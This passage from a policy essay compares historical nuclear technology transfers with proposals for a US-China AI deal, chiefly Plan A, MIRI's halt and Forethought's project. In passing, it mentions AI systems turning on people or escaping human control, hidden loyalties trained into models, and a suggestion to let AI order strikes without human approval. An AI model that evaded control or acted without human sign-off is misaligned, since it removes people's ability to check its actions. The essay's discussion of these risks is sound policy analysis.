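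Kroenig's list for 1945 to 2000 has 12 recipients of sensitive nuclear assistance: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan and Iran each had two suppliers, which makes 14 pairs. France was the supplier in five of them, China and Pakistan in three each, and the Soviet Union, Italy and Germany in one each. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in those years, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. In Kroenig's statistical analysis, assistance made a country about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons at any given time. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, assistance made acquisition about four times as likely.

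Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most in decisions to share nuclear technology. The data did not support the common belief that states sell it for money. In a talk with the same title, Kroenig (2010) explained why strategic position matters. A country with nuclear weapons is much harder to invade or threaten, so its bomb constrains any state that could otherwise have sent troops there. States are therefore less likely to help a country they could invade, and more likely to help one that shares an enemy with them. States that depend on a superpower for protection are also less likely to help, because superpowers try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and a dependent state can't risk annoying its protector.

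Lieshout expected a state far ahead of its partner to worry less about unequal gains. Kroenig found the opposite when the lead was in military power and the technology was nuclear weapons, probably because even a few bombs cancel much of a stronger state's advantage. A leader in AI might reason the same way if it thought it could no longer coerce a laggard that had good enough models.

The main weakness of this work is its small sample of 14 pairs. Reclassifying a handful could change the result, and some are hard to classify. Kroenig says Egypt tried for decades to find a supplier and failed, yet he lists French help to Egypt with plutonium reprocessing in 1980. Pakistan's three transfers went through the scientist A. Q. Khan, who took sole responsibility in 2004 and later withdrew his confession. If Khan sold mainly for money, those transfers are evidence against Kroenig's conclusion about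 motives.

The effect of help is also hard to separate from the recipient's determination. Kroenig compared recipients with similar countries that got no help and found an even larger effect. But he could match countries only on things like income, industry and rivalries, and a government that badly wants a bomb is more likely both to look for help and to succeed without it. His separate estimate for countries with weapons programmes partly addresses this problem.

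### Soviet help to China

The Soviet Union is the only supplier on Kroenig's list that helped a country, China, that soon became its military rival. It shared a long border with China and could have invaded, so by Kroenig's first condition it should have refused to help. But his second condition favoured a transfer, since both countries regarded the United States as an enemy.

Nikita Khrushchev was at first reluctant to share nuclear technology with China because doing so could have eroded Soviet military superiority within the communist bloc, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*. Historians have usually explained his change of mind by his romantic belief in world revolution and the strength of the alliance. Drawing on newly available archives, Shen and Xia (2012) argue in *Between Aid and Restriction* that he agreed in 1954 to help China develop nuclear energy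 only because he needed Mao Zedong's support in a struggle for power at home. In return, China publicly backed Soviet positions on disarmament while continuing its own weapons programme.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union and China signed a secret agreement on new defence technology, in which the Soviet Union promised China a prototype atomic bomb and its technical data. Khrushchev had survived an attempt to remove him four months earlier. From 1958 the Soviet Union trained Chinese technicians and supplied key parts for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium extraction plant at Jiuquan.

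In June 1959 Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet promise to give China a prototype atomic bomb. In a letter, his government gave its nuclear test ban talks with the United States and Britain as the reason. Shen and Xia put more weight on the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when China shelled islands held by the Taiwanese government and risked a war with the United States that could have drawn in the Soviet Union. Chinese officials had already alarmed Moscow with remarks about surviving a nuclear war. In early 1955 the Chinese ambassador said that Mao believed China could withstand 100 million or more casualties in an American nuclear attack, according to documents that the Wilson Center describes.

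Kroenig gives the same crisis as a reason for the help, arguing that Moscow feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland and wanted China to be better able to deter one. The two accounts are compatible if the crisis first made Moscow want a stronger ally and then made it doubt that China would be careful with a bomb.

By August 1960 the Soviet Union had recalled all its specialists from the Chinese weapons programme. It could also withhold whatever it had not yet delivered, but it could not undo the training it had given or, in practice, recover the parts for the two plants, which Kroenig writes it had "loaned" to China. China named its first bomb project 596, after June 1959, when the Soviet Union broke its promise. In October 1964 China tested a bomb made with enriched uranium from Lanzhou.

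The Soviet Union had kept the prototype until last, probably as a precaution. But producing fissile material had been the hardest part of earlier bomb programmes, so by 1959 China already had much of what it most needed. A leader that releases technology in stages has to know which stage the recipient would find hardest to complete alone, and the Soviet Union seems to have misjudged this.

Nobody knows how much time Soviet aid saved China. Shen and Xia's judgement that the aid laid the foundation for the Chinese nuclear programme is more cautious than two other claims and fits the evidence better. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed that their help had shortened the programme by at least 15 years. This is hard to believe, since it would mean that China could not have tested a bomb before 1979 without help. *China's Nuclear Programme* rejects the Soviet claim and argues that the aid hindered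 China in the longer term. It relies on a study by two Chinese scholars, who give examples of Soviet deliveries that never came and others that were vague. This argument also goes too far, because the first Chinese bomb used uranium from a plant with Soviet parts.

By 1969 the two countries were fighting on their border, and Mao worried about a Soviet nuclear strike. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) recounts that a Communist Party report that year told China to prepare for major nuclear wars with both superpowers. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union was considering preventive action against a programme it had helped to build, within ten years of recalling its specialists.

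The Soviet Union also could not control where the technology went next. Between 1981 and 1986 China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design, and Pakistan later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant was fully working. Michael Dennis thought that the Chinese blueprints did little for Pakistan, whereas Kroenig thinks Pakistan would have struggled without them. The technicians may have mattered more than the blueprints, because they could pass on skills that were not in the blueprints.

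### Why the United States resumed sharing with Britain

After Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, the British built their own atomic bomb and tested it in October 1952. A month later the United States tested a hydrogen device, which made the British bomb look old-fashioned, as the UK Defence Journal points out. Winston Churchill decided in 1954 that Britain should build a hydrogen bomb. Britain first tested one successfully on 8 November 1957, with a yield of 1.8 megatons, according to the Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*.

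In the summer of 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to let the United States share weapon designs, but only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own weapons. Britain was the only country that qualified. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July, and it took effect a month later. It covers classified information on the production and use of nuclear weapons, according to CVCE's *US–UK mutual defence agreement (Washington, 3 July 1958)*.

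This makes sense if Kroenig is right about what powerful states fear. Britain already had the bomb, so American help did not create another nuclear power. The United States also gave up little by revealing methods that British scientists had already found or would soon find, and it could learn from British work. Britain's first hydrogen test came about five years after the first American one in 1952, but Britain could now build the same kind of weapon.

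Fear of the Soviet Union and the wish to repair an alliance also influenced the decision, although the British test probably helped to persuade Congress. In October 1957, President Eisenhower promised to ask Congress for the change. This was two weeks before the test succeeded and three weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Eisenhower also thought the 1946 law had been a mistake, and British officials told the historian John Baylis that many American scientists, officials and politicians agreed with him.

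The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb in 1955, two years before Britain, but the United States did not offer the Soviets weapon designs. A small gap reduced what the United States lost by sharing with an ally, but it did not lead the United States to share with a rival.

The United States also shared more when Britain was making progress of its own and had something to contribute. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (NonPro Archive, 2024) quotes a 1980s memo according to which the United States "withdrew support from all but basic technology matters" between 1963 and 1971, when Britain had stopped testing. NonPro Archive thinks the main reason for the cooperation today is political rather than technical.

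Britain may even have gained from the years without American help. Sir Leonard Owen, an engineer in the British programme, said after the 1952 test that the American cut-off had been one of the best things that could have happened, because it made the British think for themselves. He had an obvious reason to be proud of the result, but withholding technology may still make the lagging state more capable and leave the leader with less influence over it.

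### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

In 1983 President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could attack first and then use such a system to stop the Soviet Union's remaining missiles. Reagan responded by offering to share the system with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at their first summit, in Geneva in 1985. Gorbachev did not find the offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum.

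They met again in Reykjavik in October 1986. On the first day Reagan proposed a treaty that would eliminate all ballistic missiles and commit the United States to sharing the benefits of missile defence. He reminded Gorbachev that the United States had offered to give up its atomic monopoly after the war. According to the American notes in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously. The United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, he said, and handing over high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought nobody would share the benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

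The next morning Reagan gave a better argument. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that the United States would share "out of our own self-interest", because a defence that everyone had would threaten nobody. Self-interest makes a promise more believable, since a state is more likely to do what benefits it. But the argument holds only if the United States preferred that both sides be safe rather than it alone. Gorbachev thought that it wanted safety only for itself, and after the summit he accused the Americans of using SDI to seek military superiority.

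By the afternoon the two sides were close on nearly everything except space-based defences. Both were willing to halve their long-range nuclear weapons in five years, give up at least their long-range ballistic missiles in the next five, and stay in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences for all ten. But Gorbachev wanted to confine research and testing of space-based defences to laboratories. Reagan's last proposal left out the word "laboratory", and he confirmed that the omission was deliberate, according to the record of the final session in the State Department's *Cold War* (1986). The talks ended without an agreement.

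The immediate cause of the failure was a dispute over testing. Gorbachev's disbelief in the sharing offer mattered because the offer was meant to make testing acceptable. If he had believed it, he would have had less to fear from American progress. He might still have opposed testing, since he also said that the Soviet Union did not want such a system and would respond in a different way.

Gorbachev had good reasons for doubt even if Reagan was sincere. The technology did not exist yet, so Reagan had nothing to hand over. Under the last American proposal, neither side could deploy defences until the end of 1996, after three more presidential elections. If each election had an even chance of producing a government that refused to share, as in the earlier example of yearly deliveries, the promise had a one in eight chance of surviving. A treaty would have improved those odds, but the Clinton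 administration replaced SDI with more modest plans in 1993. The United States would also have had a lasting reason to withhold the technology, because an opponent that understands a defensive system can look for ways to defeat it.

Gorbachev's remark about milk factories suggests that the United States might have made its offer more credible by first relaxing its restrictions on civilian equipment. A government that refuses to sell harmless goods is hard to believe when it promises to share its most advanced weapons technology. By relaxing the restrictions, the United States would have given up little and provided some evidence that it could keep a larger promise.

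### How the cases compare

| | Soviet Union and China, 1957–60 | United States and Britain, from 1958 | United States and Soviet Union, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Allies, growing apart | Close allies | Main rivals |
| Size of the lead | Large: first tests 15 years apart | Small in capability, about five years by date | Uncertain: nobody had a working system |
| Expected trend | Shrinking with Soviet help | Shrinking | Growing, if the research succeeded |
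| What the leader wanted | Political support | Information in return, a stronger ally | An end to ballistic missiles, freedom to test defences |
| Outcome | The leader stopped halfway, and the recipient became a rival | Cooperation continues, with interruptions | No transfer |

Only the Reykjavik offer involved the leader's main rival, and it failed. None of Kroenig's 14 pairs was a transfer between the two strongest powers in the technology. So no leader in these cases gave its main rival the technology they were competing over. This is a reason to doubt that the United States would share frontier AI with China, but a weak one, because leaders have rarely made such an offer and neither side had much chance to learn what would make it believable.

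The leader's relationship with the recipient explains these transfers better than the size of its lead does. The Soviet Union shared technology when it was far ahead, and the United States did so when its ally had nearly caught up, but in both cases the leader and the recipient had a common enemy. The United States and China have no such enemy, though terrorists with dangerous AI, or AI systems that escape human control, might become one if both governments feared them enough.

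The cases also offer little support for the idea that leaders share because they expect to lose their lead. Khrushchev wanted Mao's backing, Eisenhower wanted a stronger ally, and Reagan expected the United States to pull further ahead. Only Reagan asked the recipient to give up weapons. None of these governments traded part of a shrinking lead for a rival's restraint.

The United States and the Soviet Union shared some research on nuclear fusion, a possible source of electricity. At Reykjavik, while the arms talks were failing, Reagan praised a joint group of American and Soviet officials for a "breakthrough" on fusion. In 1988 the two countries began designing an experimental fusion reactor with Europe and Japan. Fusion power was decades from use, so neither government had to fear what the other might soon do with it.

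## What current AI proposals ask the leader to give up

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* proposed that the United States share most of its AI research with China, a kind of transfer that the historical cases lack. The scenario is a recommendation, unlike the group's earlier *AI 2027*, which was a forecast. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Other writers would have the United States share less, share with allies instead, or lengthen its lead before offering anything.

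### What the United States would share under Plan A

In the scenario, the United States is well ahead of China in models and computing power in 2029 and expects the gap to grow. It makes a deal with China that year, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the scenario, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains that this is mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and chipmakers keep customer records. Each government still regulates its own companies, but both raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the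 best human experts.

The largest concession is what the project calls total research transparency. Almost all algorithms, code, experiments and training runs would become visible to everyone, including the Chinese government. Anyone could buy time in the research data centres and run experiments on a model that is still in training. Model weights, much of the training data and customer data would stay protected, and even a company's own researchers could not look at the weights. With outgoing research data limited to about one megabyte a second, stealing the weights of a 10-terabyte model would take nearly four months.

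The United States would also lose much of its advantage in hardware. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a Forethought critique of the plan, Tom Davidson puts the American share of the world's AI computing power before the deal at 80 per cent and the Chinese share at 8 per cent. By 2040 the American share is 35 per cent and the Chinese share is 20 per cent, with other countries holding the rest. The American advantage over China falls from ten to one to less than two to one.

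The project also considered three less open arrangements and guessed what share of new algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under each.

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors from both countries, who publish edited reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send anything out | 14% |
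| A ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, since there is no such research | Nothing new to leak |

The project calls these guesses very rough and says it lacks security expertise. If the guesses are about right, filtered transparency would give away 70 per cent as much as full publication, mainly because researchers carry ideas out in their heads. A leader that wants both inspections and secrecy would have to keep its researchers on site, which few of them would accept.

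### What it would get in return

The project's main reason for publishing so much is to help governments make better rules. An official who wants to know whether a new training method is dangerous must now rely largely on the company that wants to use it. If the evidence were public, academics and competitors could check the company's answer. Publication would also make it harder for a company or a government to train a hidden loyalty into models that other people depend on.

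Requiring companies to publish their methods at once should also weaken the incentive to race. Today's models do much of their reasoning in words that people can read, which helps researchers notice bad behaviour. A model whose reasoning nobody could read might be more capable, so each company now has a reason to work on one in case a competitor does. A company that had to publish its methods at once would take on the danger without gaining an advantage. Li Gan's three laboratories slowed down for a similar reason when they published everything continuously.

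Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, counts the laggard's progress as a benefit. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he said that other companies and countries should be able to catch up, so that a few executives or one president cannot control all the strongest systems. An American government is unlikely to count this as a benefit. For the United States, the main benefit is that it could slow down without China overtaking it.

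How much that is worth depends on how dangerous a race would be. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people under current conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race, and the race has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the whole prize, racing is worth 40 per cent of the prize. The leader should then accept a deal with a 15 per cent risk if it keeps more than about 47 per cent of the prize. An official who saw the same chance of winning, but put the risk at 10 per cent in a race and 5 per cent under a deal, should demand about 76 per cent. A leader with a growing lead could therefore accept a nearly even split only if it thought racing was extremely dangerous.

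Kokotajlo adds that a president could use superintelligence to end American democracy, whereas nuclear weapons are of little use in domestic politics. This gives Americans a reason to want an AI deal that they did not have for a nuclear deal in 1946, though a president who wanted that power would have a reason to refuse.

### How Plan A would punish a breach

Once a laggard has the leader's methods, it loses little if the leader stops publishing. The plan therefore makes each country's new data centres vulnerable to the other. Most American machines would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and their chips would stop working if China stopped sending encrypted permission messages. Chinese machines would be in Canada on the same terms. Chip factories and robots would go into zones that the other country could also destroy. The project's name for this is mutually assured compute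 destruction.

Kokotajlo wants both countries to return to roughly where they stood before the deal if it collapses. Each would keep some chips in storage beyond its rival's reach, in the same ratio as before the deal, so the United States would recover its ten-to-one advantage in hardware. But it would not recover its lead in know-how because, as Forethought points out, China would keep the published algorithms and probably the latest chip technology.

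Davidson worries more that computing power keeps growing while research is on hold. In the scenario it grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes AI-driven AI research about five times faster. If the deal collapsed, progress that would once have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some experiments take a fixed time, no matter how many chips a laboratory has. The 2040 figure is therefore probably much too short, but even a month would leave governments little time to react.

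A collapse could also bring in many more competitors. By the late 2030s, companies in several countries would have large data centres and the same published methods, including any that governments had banned as too dangerous to use. The resulting race among many nearly equal developers could be harder to stop than today's. If Europe had caught up, for example, the United States might have to rely on China to destroy some of Europe's data centres.

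Growth in computing power makes secret programmes less of a threat. Inspectors might miss up to 1.5 per cent of the original stock of chips, but by 2033 those chips would be about 0.015 per cent of the total. Alexander reports an estimate that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But the hidden chips would matter again if the two countries destroyed each other's data centres.

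It is also doubtful that either government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation discourages a country from launching a nuclear attack. Under Plan A, the same fear would protect a cheater, because the country that catches it is supposed to attack even though it would then lose its own data centres and much of its industry. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but it would also exclude people who might recognise a false alarm.

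Davidson leans towards stopping the growth of computing power and letting software improve slowly instead. Governments could always build more data centres later, but they would probably not agree to demolish ones they had already built. Stopping that growth would presumably also preserve more of the American lead in hardware. However, software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and relying on software progress might bring AIs with unreadable reasoning into use sooner. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and he remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

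The deal would also have to last from 2029 to 2040. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, though the START treaties held for decades. If the deal has an even chance of surviving each presidential election, as assumed earlier, it has a one-in-four chance of surviving both the 2032 and 2036 elections.

### The dispute over whether it is a deal

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan explains how the two countries could watch and destroy each other's data centres but not how they would settle a disagreement. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators see no danger. The American president and Xi Jinping argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. A government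 would want better rules for settling disputes before it gave its rival that much power over its economy.

Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include. He thinks open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came, and he offered to adopt a better procedure if someone designed one. His reply is a reasonable defence of how the deal might work once it existed, but it explains less well why either government would sign.

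The critic added that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips could gain by triggering the mutual destruction for reasons unrelated to safety. A false or doubtful accusation would also be hard to disprove because, as with sabotage, it would rest on experts' disputed judgements of how dangerous a research programme had become.

The critique also questions whether China would want the deal. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in areas such as batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. Kokotajlo accepted that China would have less reason to agree if it was catching up or didn't think a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he said the United States would then have more reason to agree, because whichever side is falling behind gains more from a deal. This fits the earlier bargaining examples, but it also means that evidence that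 makes one government more willing to agree may make the other less willing.

Others object that Plan A shares too much. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted to make it a serious crime to spread advanced AI knowledge beyond researchers with security clearance, and to have American and Chinese researchers work in each other's laboratories. Otherwise, the reader feared, someone would publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the method and could each use it in secret. The project answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but it was open to stricter limits if there was enough political support.

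A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, welcomed total transparency because outside evaluators now have to justify each piece of information they want to publish. But the researcher thought it would be very hard to achieve, since companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China, and considered a more limited system of outside auditors more likely. The AI Futures Project says that Plan A could work with less transparency, and it expects leading companies and much of the American executive branch to oppose full transparency.

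The project puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because he thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. Gan's model makes a similar assumption, but nobody has measured how far it is true. If Kokotajlo is wrong, the United States would lose part of its lead before it had a deal.

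### Proposals that give China less know-how

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. It has drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and banned research towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue. Forethought's proposed project would instead continue development under American leadership, with allies as partners.

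| | Plan A | MIRI's draft agreement | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What China gets | Nearly all research, and a larger share of computing power | An end to the American advance, and inspection rights | Little, unless it joins |
| American lead at the start | Large and growing | Whatever it is when the halt begins | Large |
| What the United States gets | A verified slowdown | A verified halt | Allies' chips, equipment and political support |
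| Response to a breach | Destruction of new data centres | Action against the violator, if necessary by disabling its AI facilities | Allies could withhold chips and equipment |

MIRI accepts that the United States would give up its lead, but the United States would not have to publish its methods. The AI Futures Project says inspectors could enforce a similar ban by checking declared chips and visiting data centres, without digital access to what the chips were running. A leader worried that inspections would teach its rival too much might therefore prefer a halt over Plan A. It would also lose less know-how under a halt if the agreement failed.

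The AI Futures Project takes a halt seriously but doubts that it would last, because governments would see few benefits to offset its drawbacks. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI doesn't think Plan A would work as written, but he thinks it might produce evidence that convinced world leaders to shut the research down.

A commentary from the Institute for Law and AI considers a joint American-Chinese laboratory with computing power split between the two countries. Researchers working side by side would notice cheating more easily than inspectors who visited occasionally. But if each country physically controlled its share of the machines, China could leave with the laboratory's methods and the machines to use them. As in Gan's game, equal computing power would leave the United States little time to respond. A joint laboratory would have to make inspections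 much less burdensome, or keep the machines where neither government could seize them.

Forethought's design, modelled on Intelsat, would require the United States to concede the least to China. The project might give Washington enough support to slow its own companies, but China would receive nothing in return for restraint.

### Lengthening the lead before sharing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI progress by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace within the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to taking only the first of these steps without waiting for others. His earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), argued that democracies should first gain a clear lead, partly by limiting their rivals' access to chips, and then offer the benefits of AI to more and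 more countries in return for their support.

This order protects the leader, because the leader gives away benefits instead of know-how and can stop at any time. But the laggard must wait until the leader has the least need to be generous. A longer lead gives the leader more bargaining power, but also gives the laggard more reason to turn to sabotage while it still can.

Supporters of a longer lead also want time for safety work. The AI Futures Project calls one version of this Plan C, in which the leader uses up its lead on safety work without making a deal. Whether that is enough depends on how long the work takes. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Kokotajlo thinks making superintelligence safe would probably take more than a year, and he isn't sure even a decade would be enough. If a year is enough, the United States could reasonably keep its know-how and use its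 lead for the work. But a decade is longer than any lead anyone expects, so the United States would need China to slow down too if the work took that long.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. The United States would race because it expected superintelligence to bring decisive military power. China, expecting the same, would then have a strong reason to attack before the United States finished. Haste would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI, and a government that kept control could use it to undermine democracy at home. They conclude that both states would do better to cooperate, provided each can trust the other to hold back.

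The argument is strongest against a leader that intends to reach superintelligence as fast as it can. Anthropic wants a longer lead partly so that American companies don't have to hurry, which avoids some of the danger. But China could not easily tell a leader that was extending its lead for safety from one that was about to reach superintelligence, so it might respond to both the same way.
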